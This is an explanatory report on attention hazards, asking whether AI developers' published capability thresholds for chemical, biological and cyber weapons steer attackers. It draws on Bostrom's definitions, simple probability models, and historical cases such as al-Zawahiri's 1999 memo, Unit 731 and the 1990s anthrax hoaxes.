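# Attention hazards from naming the dangerous capabilities that AI safety thresholds target

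## What is an attention hazard, and what do AI capability thresholds name?

An attention hazard is the added risk that comes from drawing attention to a dangerous idea or fact, even one that people could already look up. The concept comes from philosophical work on how true information can do harm. It is now relevant to AI because the companies that build the most capable systems publish descriptions of the abilities they would treat as dangerous in a model, along with the precautions they plan to take. Some people fear that these descriptions help readers who want to do harm.

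For example, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publicly commits in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) to keeping extra protections on AI systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. In September 2026 the company reported that its newest model was at that level. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (a system card is the account of testing that a developer releases with a model), Anthropic judges that the model "could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon". Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the general public with safeguards meant to block that kind of help. Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly.

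Both documents are public. Somebody planning an attack would learn from them that a leading developer worries about biology and chemistry, and about beginners, and thinks a model can already help beginners with known weapons. Legislators, rival developers and biosecurity researchers can use the same information to decide what to prepare for. The dispute is over whether the attacker gains anything real, and whether that gain is large enough to justify telling everyone else less.

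### Frameworks, threat models and uplift

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer or government says stronger safeguards are required. Developers set out their thresholds in safety frameworks, which also cover what happens when a model reaches one. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. Governments have since taken up the idea. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Developers therefore now name some capabilities with the law in mind. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance document to show how its practices line up with the Californian and European rules.

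Companies differ in what they do when a model reaches a threshold. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model at the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. Since February 2026, it has separated the steps it will take on its own from more ambitious ones that it recommends to the whole industry and says it cannot commit to alone. That change matters a good deal to Anthropic's critics, but it matters less to the question of attention because the company names the abilities it fears in both versions.

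Each threshold is based on a threat model, a description of who might cause a harm, by what route, and which capability would help them. Thresholds for the same kind of weapon can have different threat models. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons is based on people with, for example, an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, while its threshold for new weapons is based on a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs. A beginner may need someone to explain why an experiment failed, but a funded team can hire someone to do that and may lack only a rare specialist.

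Uplift is the extra ability that an AI system gives a person compared with the tools they already had. Companies measure it from different baselines. OpenAI's biological and chemical threshold uses the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's threshold for new weapons uses a hypothetical world with only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed year is useful because if the baseline moved forward with each release, every model might look like a small step beyond the last one while the absolute ability kept growing. But a fixed year also becomes outdated, and the right baseline remains an open question. Uplift refers only to help from the model, so testing the model will not measure whatever an attacker gains by reading that the developer is worried.

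### What the thresholds say, word for word

Anthropic's current thresholds are in version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026. The threshold for "non-novel" weapons covers AI systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to create or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". It does not specify a pathogen, a chemical, or the particular difficulty that the model would help a beginner overcome.

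The threshold for "novel" weapons is more detailed. It covers systems that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that Anthropic regards as the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind. Footnotes add a scale of harm (comparable to COVID-19 or worse) and a rough number of specialists (hundreds, for instance). Anthropic (2026) notes in its version history that it revised this threshold in May to fit the threat model better. The corresponding 2025 threshold concerned substantial help to "moderately resourced state programs", with the design of new weapons as one example among several. The newer wording is more revealing in one respect, because Anthropic now states which obstacle it thinks is holding such projects back. People in the field already know that expertise is scarce, but this is about as close as the policy comes to identifying a weak spot.

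The novel-weapons threshold, which Anthropic calls CB-2, was still in use in November 2026. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the system card for the next Claude model in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. He agreed with Anthropic that the model had not reached CB-2, but complained that readers could not tell what test result would have changed the company's decision.

OpenAI's wording is similar. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post criticizing the 2025 revision, quotes the High threshold for biology and chemistry, which covers models that give novices (anyone with "a basic relevant technical background") "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. "Counterfactual" means beyond what the novices could have done with unlimited access to 2021 tools. The post objects that this could describe a model that enables 0.01% of novices or one that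 enables all of them.

OpenAI restated its Critical threshold for computer security on 7 August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model then in preparation, had reached the threshold. A model reaches it if it can find and develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human involvement. (A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw for which the software's maker has no fix ready.) A model also reaches it if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. The threshold's definition names no product, operator or flaw.

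The complaints above suggest that a threshold could be precise enough for outsiders to check without being useful to attackers. If OpenAI stated what share of novices it had in mind, or Anthropic stated the score that would trigger CB-2, outside experts would have a much firmer test and an attacker would know no more about which weapon to attempt. The critics are mostly asking for quantities like these rather than details about methods.

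The companies also word their biological thresholds very similarly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, a brief from an industry body, compares the wording that six of its members used as of May 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It finds slight variations on one core threshold, which it calls "non-expert uplift". A model crosses this threshold when it makes people with limited scientific training significantly more able to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats than their other resources would. The help could be specialised knowledge, troubleshooting or step-by-step instruction, as long as it meaningfully reduces the expertise, money or time that a low-skilled attacker would otherwise need.

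The six thresholds differ in their details. Amazon asks whether a non-expert could "reliably" succeed. Google DeepMind's version concerns an actor with few resources and an event with mass casualties, while Microsoft has separate levels for people with different amounts of training. All six qualify the uplift with a word like "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Forum concedes that developers must use their own judgment about what that word means. It also cautions that information alone may not be enough, because an attacker would still need a laboratory and materials, so it treats crossing a threshold mainly as a signal to assess further or add safeguards. Because the six firms use nearly the same language, deleting one company's threshold would remove very little from public view.

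### A field, a type of help, or a specific weakness

These documents name dangers at different depths, and much of the disagreement becomes easier to follow once the depths are separate.

| Level of naming | What a reader learns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A field | Which area of science or technology worries the developer | OpenAI's governance document covers cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control, as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks |
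| A type of help | Who might benefit from the model, and with what sort of task | The Frontier Model Forum's threshold includes troubleshooting for people with little scientific training |
| A specific agent, step or weakness | Which weapon, which hard part of making it, or which flaw in a system | Anthropic plans to identify "specific threat pathways" for new weapons and to share them with policymakers |

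Nearly everything in the published thresholds belongs to the first two rows. The exception is the pathways in the last row. Anthropic publishes only its intention to work on these and names policymakers as the audience.

The boundaries are less clear than a table suggests. Alongside its core threshold, the Forum lists tasks on which developers might test a model, such as acquiring materials and equipment, or troubleshooting the protocols behind a weapon's design. These tasks still describe a type of help, but a reader could take them together as a rough outline of the work. OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology, as the Forum recorded it in 2025, refers to new threats comparable to those in the top class of a US government list of dangerous agents. It names no agent, but it points the reader to a public list. A threshold describes a possible danger, but once a company applies it and says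 that a particular model has the capability, readers also learn which product to try.

Researchers have also published lists. In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Holden Karnofsky sketched a set of "tripwire capabilities", abilities that should trigger stronger precautions once a model has them. His list covers several fields and includes expert-style advice on chemical and biological weapons for people of modest skill, the same type of help that the companies name. Jaspreet Pannu and her co-authors focused on one field in a 2025 paper on the dual-use capabilities of biological AI models, meaning those useful for both good and harm. They argued that testers should prioritize capabilities that could contribute to pandemic-scale outbreaks. Their list distinguishes between kinds of biological tasks, so it is more specific than the thresholds quoted above, but it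 has the same purpose the companies give, which is to tell testers what to test for.

### Bostrom's definitions

Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) gave the terms "information hazard" and "attention hazard" their usual meanings. An information hazard is a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom's definition excludes false information, though that can also hurt people. For example, most of the neighbours may know that a family goes away every August, but that fact becomes an information hazard if it might reach a burglar.

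Bostrom then divides these hazards by the form the information takes. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the code for the family's alarm or, among Bostrom's own examples, the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, without the details needed to carry it out. One example is the thought that holiday photographs on social media show which houses are empty. It includes no address, but a capable burglar could work out the rest. Bostrom adds that a bare demonstration can be enough, since anyone who learns that a nuclear bomb works knows that an effort to build one could succeed.

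An attention hazard arises when pointing to an especially potent idea or piece of data raises the risk, "even when these ideas or data are already 'known'". Suppose a family's back gate has a broken lock that anyone walking down the alley can see. A notice on the front lawn about the family's worries over the gate would reveal no secret, but it might bring the gate to the mind of a burglar who had been thinking about windows. The notice would raise the gate's salience, which is how readily an option comes to mind for someone choosing among many, not whether they know of it. Bostrom reasons that an attacker has a vast number of options to search, and that attention narrows the search.

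His "signaling hazard" is distinct from an attention hazard, though he uses the verb "signal" to explain the latter. A signaling hazard concerns what a message reveals about its sender. His example is a serious academic who avoids a worthwhile subject because cranks are fond of it and colleagues might take the interest as a sign of flakiness. A company that publishes a threshold may well reveal something about itself, such as how responsible it wishes to appear, but this report is concerned with what the reader learns about the danger.

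By these definitions, the thresholds contain no data hazards. They do contain the idea that an AI system might make up for an attacker's lack of training, which could itself be a hazard for a reader who had never thought of it. For everyone else, the only remaining concern is attention. Bostrom's paper cannot settle how large that effect is, because he catalogued the ways information can cause harm but expressly declined to estimate how common or serious they are, or how they compare with the benefits of openness.

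People in the dispute have therefore had to make that estimate themselves, and they disagree. Some hold that naming a dangerous capability guides attackers towards it. Others reply that the dangers in the thresholds are already so well known that naming them adds almost nothing. Some also worry, as Bostrom did, that visibly withholding information can reveal to attackers that it is valuable. Others think a developer can safely name a field or a type of help, but should share specific agents, steps and weaknesses only with people who can act on them.

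## How could naming a known danger help an attacker?

Bostrom's concept of an attention hazard starts from the attacker's problem of choosing among countless ways to do harm. Some would work far better than others, and finding a good one takes time and judgement. Sensible defenders make the same comparison so that they can concentrate on the threats they fear most. If they discuss those threats in public, the attacker can start from their conclusions. Bostrom imagines a society that talks mainly about defending itself against viruses. An adversary could infer that viruses are more promising than conventional explosives. He adds that the better defenders become at finding their own worst vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions are to an attacker.

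Any of these steps can fail. The attacker may already have a favourite method and not be searching for one. Defenders may fear the wrong thing. Choosing a method may also be the easy part, as the security technologist Bruce Schneier believes. In 2006 he ran a contest on his blog for the most unlikely yet plausible terrorist plot. It drew 782 comments, and some readers emailed to accuse him of helping terrorists. In *The Scariest Terror Threat of All* (2006), Schneier replied that "good terrorist ideas are a dime a dozen" and that attackers struggle with everything that comes afterwards, such as finding recruits, coordinating them and avoiding mistakes.

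The glut of ideas does not count against Bostrom's argument, which depends on it, because 782 plots are harder to sort through than three. Schneier's point about execution is a stronger objection. If nearly every plot fails for lack of competent people, it matters much less which one the attacker picks.

### Four things a warning can change

A warning affects an attacker's search, or choice among options, by making one option more noticeable. It could also help an attacker in three other ways, which people in the debate often fail to distinguish.

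Naming a known danger can change an attacker's belief about what is feasible. A person may know that a weapon exists but have dismissed it as beyond their ability. An official who calls it easy to make gives them a reason to reconsider, and al-Qaeda's Ayman al-Zawahiri said in a 1999 message that American warnings had this effect. AI thresholds bear on this belief more than older warnings did, because developers are saying that a model might supply skills the reader lacks.

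Fear can also make a weapon more attractive. Bale and Ackerman, in *Recommendations on the Development of Methodologies and Attributes for Assessing Terrorist Threats*, argue that terrorists' most important motive for using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons would be psychological impact. Such an attack might frighten the public more by killing a couple of dozen people than a bombing that killed hundreds. Alarming talk can therefore make these weapons more useful to terrorists by adding to the public's fear, even if every attacker already knows the facts. Leitenberg (2009), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of Bioterrorism*, accused American officials and experts of such talk for years, in effect explaining to terrorists why biological weapons would be so useful to them.

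Finally, a warning might help a plotter persuade recruits and backers. The plotter could show a doubtful chemist that a government or a leading AI company takes the idea seriously. This is the most speculative of the four effects, and the warning could instead deter the chemist, who might conclude that the authorities are watching for such plots.

The usual reply to worries about attention is that everybody already knows about these dangers. This reply is good when the worry is about choice and fair when it is about feasibility. It is weaker when the worry is about fear, which can keep growing long after the facts are familiar, though a dry sentence about "significant uplift" in a company's policy document is unlikely to frighten many people.

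### How much difference could a warning make?

In an invented example, an attacker knows of 20 options and is equally likely to pick any of them. One would succeed 5% of the time, and each of the others 0.5%. The attacker's overall chance of success is 0.725% (5% × 5% + 95% × 0.5%). If a public warning draws attention to the most potent option and raises the attacker's chance of picking it from 5% to 30%, the overall chance of success rises to 1.85%, about two and a half times the earlier figure, even though the attacker has learned of no new option.

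In general, the change in the overall chance of success equals the change in how often the attacker picks the named option, multiplied by the gap between that option's success rate and everything else's. In this case that is 25 percentage points times 4.5 percentage points, or 1.125 points. The result is very sensitive to both numbers:

| What the warning names | Chance of picking that option | Overall chance of success |
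|---|---|---|
| The potent option, until then one of 20 | 5% to 30% | 0.725% to 1.85% |
| The potent option, already the favourite | 60% to 65% | 3.2% to 3.425% |
| A field with five options in it, one of them potent | 5% to 10% for the potent one | 0.725% to 0.95% |
| An option harder than the rest (0.1% success) | 5% to 30% | 0.48% to 0.38% |

The attacker in the second row is the most dangerous of the four, but the warning adds little to that danger, because most of the harm came from the option becoming famous.

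In the third row, the warning names only a field, as most AI thresholds do. The attacker's interest in the whole field rises from 25% to 50%, the same 25-point shift as in the first row. But the attacker still has to choose among five options, four of them no better than average, so the gain is only a fifth as large. This supports the intuition that naming "biology" is much safer than naming a particular agent or step, though naming the field still helps the attacker.

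The analysis so far assumes that defenders do nothing with the warning, which underestimates them. In a 2007 post that Schneier quoted in *Entries Tagged "movie-plot threat contests"*, a New York Times blogger who had asked readers for attack ideas called this a public service, presuming that far more people who fight terrorism read his blog than terrorists do. Comparing the numbers of readers is weak support for publicity, because one attacker may act on an idea that a thousand defenders merely find interesting. A better test is how much defenders would have to lower the potent option's success rate to cancel the effect of the warning. In the first row of the table, they would have to cut it from 5% to 1.25%. In the second row, a cut to about 4.65% would be enough. Defenders who name an obscure danger therefore need a good plan for dealing with it, while for a notorious one almost any improvement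 justifies the publicity.

### Real attackers do not pick evenly

Few attackers start by choosing a weapon. Bale and Ackerman describe a process in which ideology first limits the targets a group regards as legitimate. The group then narrows these targets according to its aims, its abilities and what it learns from surveillance, and then chooses weapons to suit. They call this account highly schematic and say that some groups are far more impulsive. Still, a warning about a type of weapon would reach many groups either late in their planning or too early to be useful.

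Historians find that modern terrorists rely almost exclusively on the gun and the bomb, and a group's goals and size do much to explain which it prefers (Koehler-Derrick and Milton, 2019, *Choose Your Weapon*). Jackson and Frelinger (2007), in *Rifling Through the Terrorists' Arsenal*, found significant differences between groups' technology strategies in a random sample of incidents. So an average across attackers may not describe any of them very well.

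If the attacker would have chosen the potent option only 0.1% of the time, and a warning multiplies this by six, as in the first row of the table, the chance of choosing it rises to 0.6%. The overall chance of success then rises from about 0.505% to 0.527%. A warning can therefore make an attacker several times more likely to choose the potent option and still add little expected harm, at least if all successes are equally bad.

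### Diverting attackers to options likely to fail

Defenders' fears can also mislead an attacker, as in the last row of the table. If the weapon defenders fear is harder to use than a bomb, an attacker who gives up bombs to pursue it becomes less likely to succeed at all. Leitenberg's account of the record up to 2009 gives some support for this. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to produce biological weapons from 1990 to 1993, and al-Qaeda tried between 1997 and 2001, but neither obtained a strain capable of causing disease. Leitenberg wrote that no terrorist organisation had yet mastered the most elementary aspects of microbiology.

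He took no comfort from it, and severity is a good reason not to. Suppose a success with any ordinary option kills 10 people, while a success with the harder option kills 1,000. The warning then cuts the attacker's chance of success by a fifth but raises the expected number of deaths per attacker from just under 0.1 to about 0.34. Because the named option is five times less likely to work, diverting attackers towards it reduces expected harm only if it would be less than five times as deadly. AI thresholds cover certain weapons because developers think a successful attack with them could be catastrophic, so a warning that sends attackers towards those weapons probably increases expected harm unless their chances of success are close to nil.

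Nobody knows these chances with any precision. In *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025) propose a scoring system that researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy institute, could use to decide which findings to publish. They caution that their risk matrix puts small probabilities such as 0.01% and 1% in the same bin, which can hide differences of orders of magnitude in expected harm. People who agree that an attack is "very unlikely" may therefore disagree by a factor of 100 about how much a warning matters.

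### What if an idea comes out ten years early?

In *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*, Chris Bakerlee and Tessa Alexanian (2024) give newcomers to biosecurity a sample calculation about a hypothetical new bioweapon design that accounts for 5% of catastrophic biological risk over the next 30 years. If everyone keeps quiet, others will rediscover the design in ten years and discuss it widely, so the world will be exposed for 20 years. If it becomes common knowledge today, the world will be exposed for 30 years, or 50% longer. They assume that risk grows in proportion to exposure and conclude that early disclosure could add "2.5 percentage points" to the total 30-year risk.

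The guidance gives the increase as 2.5 percentage points, but it should be 2.5% of the existing risk, which is half of 5%. If the chance of a biological catastrophe over the 30 years were 4%, early disclosure would raise it to 4.1%, whereas an increase of 2.5 percentage points would raise it to 6.5%. The corrected increase is still serious for a single disclosure, given how many people might die, but in this example it is 25 times smaller than the guidance's figure.

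Bakerlee and Alexanian call their example contrived, and its assumptions deserve some pressure. Risk may not grow evenly with time. If few people could build the weapon in the first decade, each of those years might carry only a quarter of the danger of a later one. Early disclosure would then add about 0.6% to the total risk instead of 2.5%. The ten-year delay is a guess too. In its defence they observe that ideas which look obvious afterwards can take surprisingly long to arrive, as when Darwin reached natural selection about 20 years before Wallace. (Wallace did get there, of course.)

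They also leave defence out of the calculation. With their figures, defenders who learned of the design ten years early would have to halve the danger from it in the remaining 20 years for disclosure to cause no net increase in danger. If the early years were only a quarter as dangerous as the later ones, defenders would need to cut the later danger by only one eighth. Bakerlee and Alexanian doubt that defenders would often gain much. They argue that biological weaknesses are much harder to patch than software ones, and that for many threats the best responses are broad ones that people should pursue anyway, such as cleaner indoor air, protective equipment and adaptable vaccines.

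But broad measures need funding. *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?*, a post addressed to the effective altruism movement, gives the example of powered respirators. At $500 each, enough for 1% of the world's population would cost $40 billion, and advocates can hardly justify that without explaining which dangers ordinary equipment would not stop. One commenter replied that natural pandemics justify stockpiles of basic equipment and that the risk of laboratory accidents probably justifies the better kind. If so, advocates would need to name a deliberate threat only for the few measures that nothing else would justify.

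The calculation has a more basic limit when applied to AI thresholds, because it concerns a new design, and disclosing one gives attackers an idea they did not have. If a danger is already common knowledge, there is no ten-year delay to lose. Bakerlee and Alexanian consider it generally safe to discuss well-known dangers, and reserve their caution about attention for facts that are public but obscure. Commenting on the post about respirators, Alexanian acknowledged that more conservative people might consider the guidance itself an attention hazard, since it tells readers that harmful information can be generated. That standard would seem to rule out publishing any rule about dangerous information.

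### Which attackers would it help?

Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) argue in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that the risk of sharing easily discovered information depends on who the likely attackers are. If they are few and highly sophisticated, defenders can share it widely, because the attackers probably have it or will soon find it. If there are many unsophisticated attackers, publicising it can be risky, because many of them would never have found it alone.

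The attention hazard should therefore be greatest for novices, who have done the least searching, but they are also the least able to carry out whatever they choose. A beginner who switches to a pandemic weapon after reading a company's policy would fail in most cases. Lewis and colleagues also compare a dangerous project to a puzzle and argue that the hardest piece to discover is the most hazardous one to reveal. That piece may be practical know-how that scientists seldom write down. Stating in a threshold that attackers lack this know-how doesn't give it to them.

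At the other extreme, a government with a weapons programme has little need of a company's list because it can pay specialists to compare the options, though it may be interested to learn what a rival fears. A skilled insider has little need of the list either. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 came from a scientist who had worked at a US Army biodefence laboratory for 27 years and would already have known about anthrax.

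That leaves organised groups that have some money and a few educated members and are not committed to one method. They can act on a suggestion, and they may not have searched thoroughly for methods themselves. They also want to frighten an audience and need recruits, so all four effects could apply to them. A careless warning probably matters most with these groups, but there are few of them and most keep to guns and bombs.

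### When an AI system can suggest the options

Uplift, meaning help from an AI model, can reverse this effect, especially for novices. In the last row of the table, the warning reduced success because the named option worked only 0.1% of the time. If uplift raised this to 2%, the same warning would raise the attacker's overall chance of success from 0.575% to 0.95%, because it would direct novices to an option they might manage. Anthropic's judgement that its model could give novices this kind of help therefore matters for how it words its warnings, as well as for how it guards the model. If its safeguards work, novices' chances stay low, and so does the risk from naming the danger.

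AI also makes the search itself easier. *Biosecurity and AI Risks and Opportunities* argues that future models, without safeguards, could help attackers brainstorm everything from general planning to obtaining equipment. It rejects the objection that such models only repeat public information, because a chatbot can pick out what a user needs even if the user doesn't know how to ask for it, whereas a search engine returns pages loosely related to a query. Bakerlee and Alexanian make a similar distinction. They think it is safe to discuss whether language models can explain classic biological weapons, but they would be wary of publishing information about models' ability to think up new ones.

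Public warnings could matter less to attackers if AI models make search easier. An attacker who can ask a compliant model for a ranked list of dangers does not need to infer one from a company's policy document. Most attackers would first have to get past a model's refusals or find a model that does not refuse. For those who can do neither, the public warning keeps whatever value it had.

Warnings could also come to matter more, because a model can produce hundreds of plausible plots as easily as Schneier's readers did, and a beginner has no good way to tell which would work. Reliable judgement about that would then be scarce, and a developer that has tested its model with experts has some it could reveal. A threshold that names only a field or a type of help reveals little of that judgement, but a published ranking of the plans a model could carry furthest would reveal a great deal, even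 if every plan on the list were already public.

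## Have public warnings led attackers to a weapon or a weakness?

The case people cite most often is a message about chemical and biological weapons that Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy in al-Qaeda, wrote on 15 April 1999. He was writing to Muhammad Atef, who ran the group's Military Committee. Al-Zawahiri wrote that despite the weapons' extreme danger, "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention ..." by repeatedly voicing concern that they were simple to make from easily available materials.

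The message came to light by chance, when the Wall Street Journal reporter Alan Cullison bought two computers in Kabul for $1,100 in late 2001. According to a summary of his *Atlantic* article in ArtsJournal (2004), the desktop and laptop had been stolen from al-Qaeda's central office the night before the city fell. Al-Zawahiri had been the desktop's main user, and it held nearly a thousand text documents going back to 1997. The message is unusually good evidence of terrorists' motives because al-Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague and had no reason to flatter or frighten an American reader.

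### What al-Zawahiri read, and what came of it

Al-Zawahiri had also just read most of a book about these weapons, and he shared what he had learned with Atef. He told Atef that other countries had been thinking about them since before the First World War, and he believed they could be as destructive as nuclear weapons. The book had also led him to further reading, including articles in leading scientific and medical journals, and he asked Atef to find someone to obtain them. The American warnings may have prompted him to start reading, but his case to Atef came largely from the books.

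He did not expect reading to be enough. "Looking for a specialist is the fastest, safest, and cheapest way", he wrote, and most of the programme's later troubles involved specialists. He and Atef started the programme in May 1999 under the code name "Yogurt", with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. That was at most about 1% of the $400,000 to $500,000 that the 9/11 Commission later estimated the September 2001 attacks cost.

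Their first specialist was Rauf Ahmed, a Pakistani microbiologist who looked for anthrax in Europe. He reported that he had failed to obtain a strain that causes disease, and he complained about money. Al-Zawahiri dropped him in 2000. Yazid Sufaat, a former Malaysian army captain with a bachelor's degree, continued the work in Kandahar until the American-led invasion of October 2001. Malaysian police arrested him that December.

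How close they came is still in dispute. Harmouch (2025), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, writes that the two men obtained anthrax strains and that only the invasion stopped them. That could be consistent with Rauf's letters if the strains were harmless, such as those that laboratories use to make animal vaccines. An American commission concluded in 2005 that the programme was further ahead than intelligence agencies had first thought. Nobody has shown that al-Qaeda had a working biological weapon, but its leaders kept trying for more than two years and replaced the scientist who had failed.

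### How much can one sentence prove?

Al-Zawahiri's sentence cannot be literally true of al-Qaeda as a whole, because the group was already spending money on unconventional weapons and did not need its enemies to tell it that they existed. Bin Laden had called acquiring weapons of mass destruction a religious duty in 1998. Harmouch traces the group's interest to Sudan in the 1990s, where it paid $1.5 million for what it believed was uranium. (She reports that a test found it genuine, but the 9/11 Commission concluded it was bogus.) American officials also believed that bin Laden had invested in a nerve agent.

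On a narrower and more plausible reading, "we" means al-Zawahiri and Atef, and American talk may have persuaded these two leaders that chemical and germ weapons were within their reach. This also fits al-Zawahiri's wording, because the concern he remembered was about how easy the weapons were to produce. The warnings would then have mainly changed a belief about feasibility, and the new belief was wrong, or at least far too optimistic for a group with a few thousand dollars and no microbiologist.

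He did not say which warnings he had in mind. One candidate is from November 1997, when William Cohen, the US defence secretary, held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's people. Leitenberg has repeated an allegation that a photograph of Cohen with the bag later turned up in Afghanistan. Even if that is true, it does not show that the picture led anyone there to seek a weapon.

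George Tenet, who ran the CIA at the time, gave another explanation in his memoirs. He thought al-Qaeda became interested after Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Both explanations could be right, since that attack was one of the main reasons American officials were so worried in the late 1990s, and it may have prompted the warnings that al-Zawahiri heard. If so, keeping officials quiet would have removed only part of the publicity, because newspapers worldwide had covered the attack.

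The message is good evidence that a public warning can interest the leaders of a capable group, but poor evidence of how often that happens. A group that heard Cohen and kept using bombs had no reason to write a memo about it, so warnings that had no effect leave almost no trace. It is also impossible to know whether al-Zawahiri would have picked up the same book a year later without the warning.

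### A treaty, a cult and a wave of hoaxes

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of "bacteriological methods of warfare". According to histories of Japan's biological weapons programme, such as Sheldon Harris's *Factories of Death* (1994), the army doctor who created the programme, Shiro Ishii, read about the ban and reasoned that a weapon frightening enough to outlaw must be worth having. Ishii ran Unit 731, which experimented on prisoners in occupied Manchuria.

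If the story is accurate, it is the purest recorded case of an attention hazard, because the treaty contained no method, named no disease, and conveyed only that many governments took the threat seriously. But the evidence is weaker than al-Zawahiri's message, because Ishii's reasoning is known from later accounts of his career and not from a private note written at the time. He could also have got the idea elsewhere, since he was a bacteriologist and German agents had infected the Allies' horses and mules during the First World War. And he spent years lobbying his superiors for money, so a treaty showing that other powers worried about germ warfare would have helped his case whether or not it had given him the idea.

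Aum Shinrikyo provides even weaker evidence that public warnings lead attackers to a weapon. Its biological programme began after its candidates lost heavily in the 1990 parliamentary election. The cult put a member who had trained as a virologist in charge, and it later gave its chemical work to a chemist. Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed imprisoned members for a 2011 study, describe choices that followed the leader's apocalyptic ambitions and the skills his followers happened to have. Neither the trials nor the interviews have produced a remark comparable to al-Zawahiri's. The timing also counts against the theory, since Aum started before the great wave of American warnings and did much to cause it.

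The anthrax hoaxes of the late 1990s are better documented. A few months after Cohen's broadcast, the FBI arrested a man in Las Vegas on suspicion of possessing anthrax. The material turned out to be a harmless vaccine strain, but the arrest made national news. Clinics, schools, courts and offices around the country then received threats naming anthrax. The FBI opened 22 investigations into biological threats in 1997 and 112 in 1998, and nearly all of the threats were hoaxes.

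These figures are stronger evidence than a person's recollection of their motive, because they count what people did. They don't separate the effect of Cohen's warning from the effects of the arrest and of earlier hoaxes inspiring later ones. Still, hardly anyone would have thought of threatening a school with anthrax a few years earlier. Publicity had its clearest effect on hoaxes, which required no laboratory or specialist, only an envelope and a word that would cause panic.

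### The largest advertisement biology has ever had

COVID-19 gave biological weapons more publicity than any official could, by showing people everywhere, including terrorists, what a contagious disease can do to rich countries with large armies. Gary Ackerman, Zachary Kallenborn and Philipp Bleek considered its effect on terrorists in *The Biological Threat* (2022), a special issue of *CTC Sentinel*, a counterterrorism journal published at West Point. They concluded that the pandemic "probably has not moved the needle much".

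They reached this view by considering what different groups want. Apocalyptic cults, some radical environmentalists and some on the extreme right want to bring down a whole society or kill most of humanity, so they might see a pandemic as a proof of concept. A nationalist movement claims to represent a population, and COVID-19 showed that a contagious disease would kill the movement's own supporters along with everyone else. The lesson was therefore discouraging for most groups. The authors expected almost no change in interest in agents that do not spread from person to person.

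They rated how interested each type of group was in each type of agent before and after the pandemic, using a five-step scale. Most ratings changed by at most one step. For one class of contagious agents, for example, they raised apocalyptic cults from "high" to "very high" and lowered the extreme right by one step. The ratings are their own estimates, which they call preliminary. They add that Gregory Koblentz and Stevie Kiesel reached very similar results with a somewhat different method.

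Biological attacks are so rare that attack records could hardly show whether public warnings have led to more of them. CTC Sentinel reports 38 among more than 200,000 terrorist attacks between 1970 and 2019, or roughly one every 16 months. At that rate, we would expect about four in five years. If publicity doubled the rate, we would expect about eight. Eight or more would occur by chance in only about one in 25 five-year periods at the old rate, so a researcher might wait for at least eight before declaring a change. That test would miss the doubling about half the time, even with five years of data.

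Most of what has emerged since 2022 is propaganda. Harmouch quotes an al-Qaeda commentary that dwelt on the ruined economies of major nations and on armies "pinned down by an invisible enemy". In 2022 al-Qaeda published a book that one of its late commanders wrote during the pandemic's first year, urging jihadists to acquire nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. In 2023 its de facto leader, Saif al-Adel, wrote that the terror such weapons cause is itself a deterrent. Harmouch takes these statements as evidence of renewed intent.

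They do show that al-Qaeda noticed the pandemic and saw how fear of disease might help its cause. But a group can easily talk about terrible weapons without building one, and the talk frightens people either way. Harmouch also holds that al-Qaeda has wanted these weapons continuously since the 1990s, which makes it hard to argue that the pandemic awakened its interest in 2020.

### What else decides the choice of weapon

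Research on groups that pursue unconventional weapons has found influences that a public warning would barely affect. Ackerman and his co-authors cite work linking the pursuit of such weapons to a group's size, experience, alliances with other groups and the kind of state it operates in. Religiously motivated groups, particularly Islamist ones, have shown the most interest in biological weapons overall, while apocalyptic cults probably have the most interest in sophisticated biological weapons. A group that wants recruits or concessions can get most of what a biological weapon offers from a bomb, more reliably and with less public revulsion.

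Fame may still influence which biological agent attackers choose. CTC Sentinel draws on a database of 107 biological plots and attacks. Researchers could identify the agent in 86 of them, and 36 of those involved ricin, a poison that most readers of newspapers or thrillers have heard of. But CTC Sentinel also classes ricin among the crude agents, which appeal to people with little training, so the count doesn't show whether attackers chose it because it was famous or because it required little skill.

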